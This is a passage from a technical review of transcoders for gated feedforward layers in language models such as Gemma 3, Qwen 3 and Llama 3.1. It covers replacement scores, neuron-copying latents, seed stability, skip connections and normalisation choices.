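Later transcoders for gated models are mostly much wider. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. The forum post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the release covers ten models and has transcoders both with and without a skip connection. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the skip connection is meant to capture any linear part of the layer's behaviour. The download page for one of the chat models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, offers many widths and L0 values for four layers and fewer for the rest. It also lists cross-layer transcoders.

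Michael Hanna and colleagues released per-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The Llama Scope project has two sets for Llama 3.1 8B, one four times as wide as the other.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured these suites and some smaller releases. The table gives their L0 values about two thirds of the way through each model, and their median replacement scores. The latents per neuron are calculated from the widths they report.

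| Model | Latents per layer | Latents per neuron | L0 | Median replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 38 | 45 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 26 | 47 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 17 | 47 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 12 | 41 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 164,000 | 27 | 19 | 0.60, from a different transcoder |
| Qwen 3 4B | 164,000 | 17 | 35 | not reported |
| Qwen 3 8B | 164,000 | 13 | 44 | 0.49 |
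| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 9 | 56 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow | 33,000 | 2.3 | 52 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wide | 131,000 | 9 | 53 | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 16,000 | 1.8 | 9 | 0.66, version unclear |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 33,000 | 4 | 7 | 0.66, version unclear |

Some of these rows aren't directly comparable. The Qwen 3 1.7B row combines the score of a transcoder from OpenMOSS, the group behind Llama Scope, with the width and L0 of Hanna's transcoder. The publisher of the two cross-layer transcoders also released per-layer skip transcoders for the same models, and it's unclear from the paper which version scored 0.66. The cross-layer transcoders' low L0 is also misleading, because latents from earlier layers add to the same output.

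For Gemma 3, the replacement score falls from 0.62 to 0.49 as the model grows. This could mean that larger gated layers are harder to copy, but at least two other things change with model size. The number of latents stays the same while the number of neurons triples, so the number of latents per neuron falls from 38 to 12. The models also get deeper, from 26 layers to 62, and depth can lower the score by itself. Suppose error nodes supply 10% of the weight into every node of an attribution graph. After $n$ steps back to the prompt, $0.9^n$ of the weight remains, which is 0.59 for five steps and 0.48 for seven. If deeper models have longer paths, their scores will be lower even when every layer is copied equally well.

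The choice of prompts adds some noise to the comparison between models. Shabalin and Piotrowski made up to 200 graphs per model from short passages of 8 to 20 tokens, keeping only those where the model's top prediction was correct. Different models get different passages right, so the scores may not all come from the same prompts.

The replacement score is also a poor measure of how closely a transcoder matches any one layer's output. The paper measures that match with FVU and reports 0.15 for the Llama 3.2 1B skip transcoder, which has 131,000 latents (16 per neuron) and an L0 of 32.

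Even a transcoder with a low score can have latents that affect the model's predictions. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied the Qwen 3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "a" or "an" before it names the profession. They found latents for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting such latents to zero made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly favoured "a", multiplying the latents by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen latents did not. These interventions worked in the 14-billion-parameter model, whose transcoders have the lowest score in the table, but they don't measure how much of the computation the transcoders missed.

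### Is gating to blame?

An autoencoder trained on a layer's output receives the results of the gate's multiplications, while a transcoder has to compute them from the layer's input. Gating should therefore hurt transcoders more than autoencoders, as it did on Gemma 2 2B.

Model size is the most obvious alternative explanation for the reversal, but there is some evidence that it isn't the whole explanation. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters and GPT-2 small has 120 million, yet the transcoders' advantage seemed to grow with size among the ungated models. For size to explain the reversal, that trend would have to turn around between 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. This evidence comes from three models in two families, and the autoencoders may have been poorly tuned.

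Normalisation is harder to rule out as a cause of the poor result on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each feedforward layer, and GPT-2 does not. Gemma 3 also has this step, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that its transcoders have a higher KL than Llama and Qwen transcoders with a similar L0. They attribute this to the extra normalisation. Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen are all gated, so gating can't explain the difference between them.

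Training recipes can matter just as much. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with two different codebases, using the same text, width (262,000 latents) and $k$ (64). On a sample of about 200,000 tokens, 259,000 latents were active at least once with one codebase, about three times as many as the 83,000 with the other.

Some of the error may come from the difficulty of training. In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an ordinary gated layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. The new layer had the same design and number of neurons as the original, and no sparsity limit, so it could in principle have copied the original perfectly. After 80,000 training steps, its FVU was still 0.023. That is well below 0.15, but it shows that a transcoder's inability to multiply can't explain all of its error.

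The open suites don't settle the question because every model in the table is gated. The models' scores range from 0.40 to 0.66, so factors other than the presence of gating can shift the score by a quarter of its full range. Those factors could easily explain a gap between one gated model and one ungated model.

### An experiment that would isolate gating

A proper test would need two language models that differ only in their feedforward layers, one plain and one gated. They would share the training text, depth, normalisation and parameter count. For each model, researchers would train transcoders and output autoencoders at several values of L0, with the learning rate tuned separately for each combination. At a matched L0, with $\Delta$ for the rise in next-token loss when a dictionary replaces a layer's output, the effect of gating would be

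$$\left(\Delta_{\text{transcoder}} - \Delta_{\text{autoencoder}}\right)_{\text{gated}} - \left(\Delta_{\text{transcoder}} - \Delta_{\text{autoencoder}}\right)_{\text{plain}}.$$

Subtracting the autoencoder's loss removes difficulties that affect both methods equally, such as outputs that are hard to describe with few latents. If the difference is clearly positive, gating makes transcoders worse relative to autoencoders. If it is near zero, the Gemma result probably has another cause. Repeating the experiment at two or three model sizes would show whether the effect grows with size.

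A gated layer has three weight matrices and a plain layer has two, so for the same number of parameters the gated layer has only two thirds as many neurons. If the plain layer has 12,288 neurons, the gated one has 8,192. A transcoder with 65,536 latents then has 5.3 latents per neuron on the plain layer and 8 on the gated layer, which favours the gated one. The experiment should therefore compare transcoders both with the same total number of latents and with the same number of latents per neuron.

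A third model could have gated layers with no activation function, leaving only the product of two linear projections. If transcoders fit this model as badly as the SwiGLU one, the multiplication causes the poor fit, and the shape of the SiLU curve matters little.

Training new models is expensive, but a rougher comparison could use two existing models of similar size, Pythia-1.4B, which is ungated, and Llama 3.2 1B, which is gated. Using the same recipe to train transcoders on both would remove differences in transcoder training and most of the difference in scale, but the models would still differ in their training text and other design choices.

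Neither Lieberum and colleagues nor Shabalin and Piotrowski report such a comparison. The Gemma Scope appendix lists its four explanations without testing them, and Shabalin and Piotrowski study only gated models.

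## What do transcoders learn from gated layers?

Much of what a transcoder learns from a gated layer copies the layer's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons of the layers they approximate. In later layers, roughly half of the latents active on a typical token were close copies of single neurons. As a group, the other latents fit the layer's slopes poorly, and in TopK transcoders few of them reappeared when training used a different random seed.

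### Copies of single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski use only the weights to test whether a latent copies a neuron. They compare the latent's encoder direction with the effective encoders of the sign-split neurons, and its decoder direction with the columns of the down projection. The latent counts as a neuron feature if both cosine similarities to the same neuron are above a threshold, which is 0.6 in some of their analyses and 0.7 in others. Chance alone would not produce similarities this high, because even the closest of 20,480 random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B would typically have a cosine below 0.1.

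In most of the transcoders, a plot of the two similarities shows a tight cluster of latents near the top of both scales, clearly separate from the rest. The gap between the groups lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the transcoder, so the exact counts depend on the threshold.

The table gives results for ten per-layer transcoders at about two thirds of the model's depth, with the threshold at 0.6. The Gemma rows use the sparser Gemma Scope 2 version. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

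| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Share of all activations | Neuron features per sign-split neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 0.6 |
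| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow | 39.4% | 64.9% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wide | 16.2% | 59.2% | 0.7 |

Neuron features are a minority of the latents in every dictionary but account for about half or more of the activations, because on average each is active more than ten times as often as other latents.

Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise in neuron features from Gemma 3 1B to 27B to the number of neurons, which grows while the transcoder's width stays the same. This can only be part of the explanation, because the number of neurons per layer triples but the number of neuron features at this depth grows more than sixfold. The 27B transcoder has, on average, more than two neuron features for each sign of each neuron, so it must contain several copies of some of them.

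These figures come from a favourable depth and the looser threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, averaged over many layers, neuron features account for 22% of activations in the first half of Gemma 3 27B and 55% in the second half. The shares for Gemma 3 4B are 22% and 53%, though the share is close to zero in its earliest layers. The paper suggests that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful targets for a sparse latent. The pattern has exceptions, such as Qwen 3 1.7B, where the share falls from 26% to 14%.

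Similar weights don't guarantee similar activations, so the paper also samples latents whose decoders closely match a neuron's and measures how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the latent is active. It reports the AUC, which is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the latent is on than on one where it is off, so 0.5 is chance. The median AUC was about 0.998 for latents whose encoders also matched with a cosine above 0.85, but only about 0.61 for those with encoder cosines between 0.3 and 0.5. This justifies requiring the encoder to match as well as the decoder.

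A neuron feature copies its neuron's direction, but it is also more selective than the neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the 32 strongest in the layer.

Neuron features are just as common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the latents in graphs from eight of nine transcoders, and about 38% in the ninth. Their share stayed at around 60% when the Gemma 3 4B graphs were pruned from 100 latents per token to 10, so they aren't just the unimportant nodes. Neuron features were much less common in the early layers.

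All of this concerns base models and mostly English text.

### Which latents match the layer's slopes?

Jacobian alignment compares the slopes of the transcoder with those of the real layer. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scores about 0.3. When Shabalin and Piotrowski recalculated the score using only some of the latents, the neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and the remaining latents scored about 0.05. The level varies somewhat between measurements, and another table in the paper gives 0.20 for the sparser Gemma Scope transcoder at this layer and 0.30 for the denser one. But across the late layers of six Gemma Scope transcoders, the curve for neuron features lies almost exactly on the curve for the full transcoder. The other latents score higher in the last few layers, and the paper doesn't explain why.

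The match between the first two scores is less surprising than it looks. If the two groups' Jacobians are orthogonal to each other, the best possible combination of them scores

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.304,$$

so adding the second group could hardly raise the total. The informative number is the 0.05.

Mixtures of neurons can score as well on this test as single neurons, even though the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. For example, if four active neurons have equal slopes and orthogonal directions, their joint Jacobian is $\sum_i d_i e_i^\top$, where $e_i$ are the effective encoders and $d_i$ the decoders. A latent that copies one of the neurons has a cosine of 0.5 with this matrix, and so does a latent that reads the equal mix of all four encoders and writes the equal mix of all four decoders. The other latents should therefore have scored well if they were mixtures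 of a few neurons active at the time, with matching weights on the input and output sides.

The real neurons score higher still. When the researchers kept only the strongest neurons on each token, matching the number of active transcoder latents, the neurons' score in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 above the transcoder's and much of the way to the maximum possible for a matrix of that rank. The comparison favours the neurons, though, because their slopes change with the input, while each latent's slope is fixed.

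A latent with a poor slope score can still reduce the output error. The paper measures only these first-order slopes, not the effect of larger interventions, and only in JumpReLU transcoders.

### Which latents come back with a new seed?

If a latent reflects something in the model, a second training run should learn it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with $k = 64$, changing only the random seed within each pair. A latent counts as stable if the other run has a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

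| Latents in the dictionary | Stable latents | Neuron features | Neuron features that are stable | Other latents that are stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 91% | 1% |

Making the dictionary about 32 times wider only slightly more than doubles the number of stable latents. The million-latent version has about 22,000, close to the number of sign-split neurons in the layer (20,480), but only about half of these stable latents are neuron features. As the dictionary widens, stable latents' share of activations falls from 30% to 14%.

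One reason for the instability is that training hardly moves many latents. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 latents, the encoders of latents that were not neuron features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions, compared with near zero for neuron features. Two runs that start from different random directions and stay near them will disagree, which is also a reason to start the encoders at the neurons' directions.

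JumpReLU transcoders behave differently. At a width of 262,000, the researchers' own JumpReLU transcoder had about 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 stable latents, so at least 54,000 stable latents were not neuron features. The researchers state that they have no explanation for these. The abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer is therefore too strong for JumpReLU. Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen 3 transcoders both use JumpReLU, so their users shouldn't assume that everything except the neuron features would change with another seed.

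Stability also means different things for latents that match a neuron and latents that don't. The neurons are the same in both runs, so latents that learn the same neuron in each run will match each other. Such matches show that training reliably finds neurons, but not that the neurons represent single concepts. A stable latent that matches no neuron is more interesting, because the two runs had no shared neuron direction to learn.

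### Better predictions with a worse copy

If transcoders mostly rediscover neurons, the neurons by themselves are a useful baseline. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the 32, 64 or 128 strongest sign-split neurons on each token and set the others to zero. Without any training, this replacement performs poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, its KL is high and its FVU is above 1.

The likely cause is Gemma 3's extra normalisation step. Suppose the pruned output has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the true one. If normalisation scales both to the same length, the squared error is $2(1 - 0.4) = 1.2$ times the squared length of the true output. The best scaling would reduce that factor to $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$.

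The fix is to multiply the pruned output by a learned square matrix. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL than the transcoders across models, but their FVU was still higher. Adding a second learned matrix from the layer's input to its output brought the FVU below the transcoders' in most comparisons but did not improve the KL.

The two measures can diverge because FVU also counts errors that don't affect later layers. Pruning removes all the weakly active neurons, which number in the thousands and together account for much of the output's variance. A transcoder's extra latents can recover some of that variance, as can a direct linear map. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

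However, the loss for the corrected neurons included a KL term, which pushed the correction directly towards good predictions, and the paper does not report finetuning the transcoders in the same way. Without that comparison, the result shows that the strongest neurons carry enough information for good predictions, but not that they carry more than a transcoder's latents do.

Lower reconstruction error is still a sensible goal within a single training recipe. Going from the sparser to the denser Gemma Scope transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B cuts the FVU from 0.156 to 0.106 and the KL from 4.59 to 1.23. But reconstruction error is a poor guide across recipes. A TopK transcoder with $k = 64$ has an FVU of 0.166, slightly higher than that of the sparser Gemma Scope transcoder, but a KL of only 0.77. Part of that mismatch may come from the target, since the Gemma Scope FVU is for the output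 after normalisation. Comparisons between methods therefore need to include KL as well, preferably after the same finetuning for each.

### What the transcoder adds

Transcoders have their clearest advantage over neurons on rare and specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", in the first six layers. For each phrase, they picked the single latent or neuron that best separated text containing the phrase from text containing only one of its two words. They then found the passage in a large web corpus that most activated the chosen unit. This passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for Gemma Scope latents on Gemma 3 4B and in 0.0% for neurons.

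The neurons had scored much better on the first part of the test, with a mean AUC of 0.988. But a neuron can separate a phrase from a limited set of near misses and still respond more strongly to something unrelated elsewhere, so these probing scores are weak evidence that a unit represents a concept. The same caution applies to the results on 113 broader classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxicity, where the best single neuron matched or beat the best latent for every model tested.

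The bigram advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder found the phrase in only 2.6% of cases. A Matryoshka version, which has to reconstruct the output from small subsets of its dictionary as well as from the whole, reached 21.7%, compared with 0.6% for the neurons. (Neurons in one MoE model do much better than those in dense models.)

A second example involves the word "red". When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word "красное", three neurons at layer 22 are active on it. One responds to "red" and to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding pieces of text such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of them is a "red" neuron. A TopK transcoder, though, had two latents whose strongest activations were all on "red" and whose weights only weakly matched any one neuron. The decoder of one is roughly

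$$0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137},$$

where each $n$ is a neuron's decoder direction. This sum has a cosine of 0.85 with the latent's decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The transcoder has combined neurons that each respond to several things into a latent that responds to one.

The example also shows that the latents found depend heavily on the particular transcoder. In Gemma Scope's attribution graph for the same prompt, the only latents related to these three neurons were neuron features. One of them responded to both "red" and "transparent", just as its neuron does. The paper treats the example as preliminary, partly because the two "red" latents in the TopK version are active together and may represent a continuous range of meanings.

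A sort eval provides more systematic evidence. In this test, a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, is given ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and must match a new passage to one of the two units. When the passages came from each unit's strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder latents. When they came from the full range of activation strengths, neurons did noticeably worse. So a neuron's label may be reliable when the neuron is strongly active and misleading when it is only moderately active. The evaluation involved no people, and the paper considers only activations on single tokens.

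The latents that aren't neuron features are still related to neurons. When a latent in Gemma Scope's layer 22 transcoder was active, the neuron it matched best was among the 128 strongest 63% of the time on average, compared with about 1% by chance. The 63% average includes neuron features, but they make up less than a tenth of the dictionary. Many of the other latents probably activate only in particular cases where a neuron is active, as the "red" latents do.

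An arithmetic experiment suggests that weakly matched latents can matter even when they seem unimportant on their own. Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, had traced two-number addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons at layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in the wide Llama transcoder that write to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 closely matched the neurons' decoders and 24 matched them less closely. Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call them artifacts. Removing only the 63 cut accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, but removing all 87 cut it to 30.6%, close to the 23.6% from removing the neurons themselves. If the 24 were only artifacts, removing them along with the 63 should not have lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points. They may act as a backup for the 63.

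### Circuits built from neurons

Two earlier papers questioned whether learned dictionaries are necessary. In one, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) treated thresholded neurons as sparse autoencoder latents and found that they can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks, according to Shabalin and Piotrowski's summary.

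In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead studied circuits, the small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and fixed the others at their average values. A good circuit preserves the preference when it runs alone, and removing it destroys the preference.

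About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect circuit, roughly the same number as for sparse autoencoder latents. This result depended on two changes from earlier work. The first was to build circuits from the neurons' activations before the down projection, which made them about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the layer's output vector, the neuron baseline in previous comparisons. The second was a better way to estimate each neuron's effect.

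That method deals with the gate's multiplication directly. For one prompt, it treats the factor $s = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ in SiLU as a constant, so the neuron's activation is $a = s\,g\,u$. Multiplying each input by the activation's slope with respect to it gives $a$ for both the gate value $g$ and the up value $u$, or $2a$ in total. The method halves both contributions so that they sum to $a$. For example, a neuron with $g = 3$ and $u = 2$ has an activation of about 5.7, and the method attributes half of it to each input.

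Arora and colleagues also repeated an analysis that the Anthropic team had done with cross-layer transcoders. The model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and they selected by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group led the model to name the capital of another state.

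These results are weaker evidence against transcoders than against sparse autoencoders, because the agreement test didn't include any transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons made a worse replacement than learned latents, which seems to conflict with these results, but they selected neurons by how active they were, not by their effect on the output. The untrained pruned neurons in Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment also did badly.

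Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit with hundreds of neurons is hard for a person to read. A follow-up paper, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automatically groups neurons that depend on the same parts of the prompt and push the output in the same direction, then uses a language model to describe each group. On the state capitals task, the automatic descriptions predicted the groups' effects on the output better than human ones did, with an average correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.65. Both kinds of description were about equally good at predicting what the groups respond to.

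Even with better grouping, the links between neurons in a circuit can't be read from the weights as the links between transcoder latents can, because the frozen gate factor and the halved slopes are valid for only one prompt. This favours transcoders only to the extent that their fixed links describe the real layer. For neuron features they describe it fairly well, but the neurons' effective encoders provide similar links without any training. For the other latents, the Jacobian results give reason to doubt that the fixed links describe the layer well.

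### A layer whose units are known

Nobody knows which units a perfect dictionary would find in Gemma or Llama. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small language model for which there is a definite answer. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each feedforward layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active on each token can contribute to the output. These neurons are much easier to interpret than those in an ordinary model. A language model's descriptions of them predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

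These ungated layers apply a ReLU to one projection and then keep the top eight values, just as a TopK transcoder does. A transcoder with 8,192 latents and $k = 8$ could therefore copy the layer perfectly. After training, its normalised error was about 0.01, far below what transcoders achieve on gated layers. But the average cosine similarity between a neuron's decoder and the closest latent's decoder was only 0.71, and for encoders it was 0.56. Random directions would give about 0.24. A sparse autoencoder did worse, with an average of 0.46 for decoders and almost four times the error.

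The test therefore supports transcoders over sparse autoencoders, but it also shows that a very accurate copy can miss many of the true units, even without a gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when they trained a gated layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. The imitation's FVU was only 0.023, but with a threshold of 0.7 it matched just 72.6% of the original neurons. With half as many neurons in the imitation, the figure dropped to 28.2%. So a neuron's absence from a transcoder isn't good evidence that the neuron is unimportant.

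Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues raises the opposite worry, that a copied neuron may not be a meaningful unit. They trained an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which had 8,192 interpretable neurons. Each neuron in the smaller layer was associated with about 150 of the original neurons, which often had unrelated meanings. A transcoder that copied the smaller layer's neurons could be stable across seeds and match the layer's slopes, but still reproduce these mixtures instead of the original neurons. Training a transcoder on the smaller layer and checking which set of neurons its latents match would show whether this happens.

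## Which training changes help on gated layers?

Two codebases can produce very different transcoders for the same gated layer, so some apparent limits of the method may come from training. Four choices could matter: whether to add a linear path from input to output, which vectors the transcoder reads and predicts, how to enforce sparsity, and how to initialize the weights. Researchers have tested initialization most directly. Most of the evidence on the other three comes from comparisons that changed several things at once.

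### A linear path around the latents

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced the skip transcoder, which computes

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training starts with $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_{\text{dec}}$ at the layer's average output, so at first the transcoder predicts that average for every input. For Gemma 3 4B, $W_{\text{skip}}$ would add only 6.6 million entries, while a dictionary of 262,144 latents needs 1.3 billion.

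The main argument for the skip connection is that $W_{\text{skip}}$ can have full rank, whereas $k$ active latents supply a linear map of rank at most $k$ on any one token. Paulo and colleagues also believe that with the skip connection, the latents don't have to reproduce the linear part of the layer.

How large is the linear part of a gated layer? Take one SwiGLU neuron and suppose that $g$ and $u$ are independent standard normal variables. The best linear fit to $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ has the coefficients

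$$\mathbb{E}[g\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u] = 0 \ \text{ for } g, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u^2] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SiLU}(g)] \approx 0.207 \ \text{ for } u.$$

The gate value's coefficient in the fit is zero because $u$ is positive and negative equally often. The neuron's variance is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SiLU}(g)^2] \approx 0.356$ by numerical integration, so the fit explains $0.207^2/0.356$, or about 12% of it, and the latents have to supply the rest. With a GELU gate, the coefficient is 0.282 instead of 0.207, and the fit explains about 19% of the variance.

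If $x$ is standard normal and each neuron's gate and up rows are orthogonal unit vectors, the same coefficient applies to every neuron, and the best linear map for the whole layer is $0.21\,W_{\text{down}}W_{\text{up}}$. This is also the layer's average Jacobian. A skip connection can therefore match the average slopes, leaving the latents to model deviations from them. These deviations can be large. At $(g,u) = (4,0)$, the neuron's slope with respect to $u$ is 3.93, of which the skip connection supplies 0.21.

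Real inputs are not Gaussian, and the result is sensitive to the input distribution. If $u$ has a mean of 1 instead of 0, the best linear fit also uses $g$ and explains about 44% of the variance. Belrose and Rigg derive such fits in closed form, but they assume Gaussian-mixture inputs and say it's unclear whether the derivation extends usefully to other distributions. So the 12% figure applies to one idealised neuron, and the share for a real layer could be quite different.

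Paulo and colleagues trained each TopK dictionary on about 8 billion tokens, then measured how much the language model's loss rose when the dictionary's output replaced the layer's output. Their two gated models were Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

| Model | Gated | $k$ | Autoencoder | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | no | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | no | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
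| Pythia 410M | no | 32 | 0.49% | not trained | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | 32 | 1.50% | not trained | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | 32 | 1.60% | not trained | 0.53% |

On Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder raised the loss by a third as much as the autoencoder did. So a transcoder of a gated layer can do better than an autoencoder on the layer's output, although Gemma Scope found the opposite on the same model. The comparison favors the transcoder, though, because its skip connection is active on every token and doesn't count towards $k$. An autoencoder can't be given the same advantage, because a linear path from input to output would let it copy its input perfectly.

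The effect of the skip connection itself shows up only on Pythia 160M, which has no gate. There, the skip connection cut the loss increase by 41% at $k = 32$ and by 60% at $k = 64$. The 60% figure is suspect because the plain transcoder did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, which suggests that something went wrong in at least one run.

In the Pythia 160M rows, the plain transcoder did worse than the autoencoder at both values of $k$, even though the layer is not gated. The model was small and the runs may have been noisy, but a transcoder can evidently do worse than an autoencoder for reasons other than gating.

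The skip connection did not make the latents harder to interpret. In a detection test, Llama 3.1 70B read a description of a latent and had to pick out the passages that activate it. On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip transcoder's latents scored 79.4% and the autoencoder's 71.7%. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 79.6% and 75.8%. On Pythia 160M with $k = 32$, adding the skip connection to a transcoder raised the score from 78.7% to 80.9%.

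These scores leave out the skip connection, which is a dense matrix with no latents to describe. Paulo and colleagues suggest analysing it through its singular vectors but leave that for later work. It does keep the links between latents fixed. If a transcoder with a skip connection sits between latent $i$ in an early layer and latent $j$ in a late one, then, with the normalisation scales held constant, latent $i$ contributes an additional

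$$z_i\,e_j^{\top} W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i$$

to latent $j$. Anyone can compute the factor that multiplies $z_i$ from the weights. It gives the size of the effect but no account of what the middle layer did.

Adding a skip connection to Gemma 3 4B's pruned neurons improved FVU but not KL, so anyone who adds one to a transcoder should check both.

### Which vectors to read and predict

Current models normalise the residual stream before each feedforward layer. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector $r$ by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

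$$x = \gamma \odot \frac{r}{\mathrm{rms}(r)}.$$

A transcoder that reads the normalised vector $x$, rather than the vector $r$ before normalisation, doesn't have to learn to ignore the length of its input. The layer gives the same output for $r$ and $2r$ because both normalise to the same $x$, but an encoder that reads $r$ has a dot product twice as large for $2r$. The transcoder would have to correct for this, and its latents can't divide by the length. Normalisation matters for a gated layer because doubling $x$ would roughly quadruple the output of every neuron with an open gate, and normalisation removes that source of variation.

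Lieberum and colleagues fold the gains into the layer's input matrices. This leaves the layer's output unchanged, since $W_{\text{gate}}(\gamma \odot n) = (W_{\text{gate}}\operatorname{diag}(\gamma))\,n$, where $n$ is the normalised vector before the gains. The transcoder can then take $n$ as its input, which always has length $\sqrt{d}$ for a vector of $d$ entries, or 48 for Gemma 2 2B. They divide both the input and the target by $\sqrt{d}$. This standardises the size of the inputs but not of the targets, so a sparsity coefficient that suits one layer may be too strong or too weak for another.

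Folding changes the encoder's coordinates, but it doesn't change which functions a transcoder can represent, because the encoder can absorb the gains. Suppose the gains are $(1, 5)$ and a neuron reads $x$ along $(1, 1)$. After folding, the same neuron reads $n$ along $(1, 5)$. If one vector came from the folded model and the other from the unfolded model, a latent that copied the neuron perfectly would have a cosine similarity of only 0.83 with it. People who download a transcoder therefore need to load the language model the same way it was loaded for training, and Lieberum and colleagues supply code for doing so.

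The extra normalisation after the layer in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 is harder to handle. It divides the output $y$ by $\mathrm{rms}(y)$, which depends on all the active neurons together, so it cannot be folded into $W_{\text{down}}$. That leaves two possible targets, each with a drawback.

A transcoder can be trained to predict the layer's output after normalisation, as the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders are. This vector enters the residual stream, so the loss measures errors at the size they have there. But the target is no longer a sum of neuron outputs with fixed weights. Suppose a neuron has the same gate and up values on two tokens, but the other neurons make the whole output twice as large on the second. After normalisation, the neuron's contribution is half as large on the second token. A latent that reads only the neuron's direction has the same activation on both, so it can't capture this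 change.

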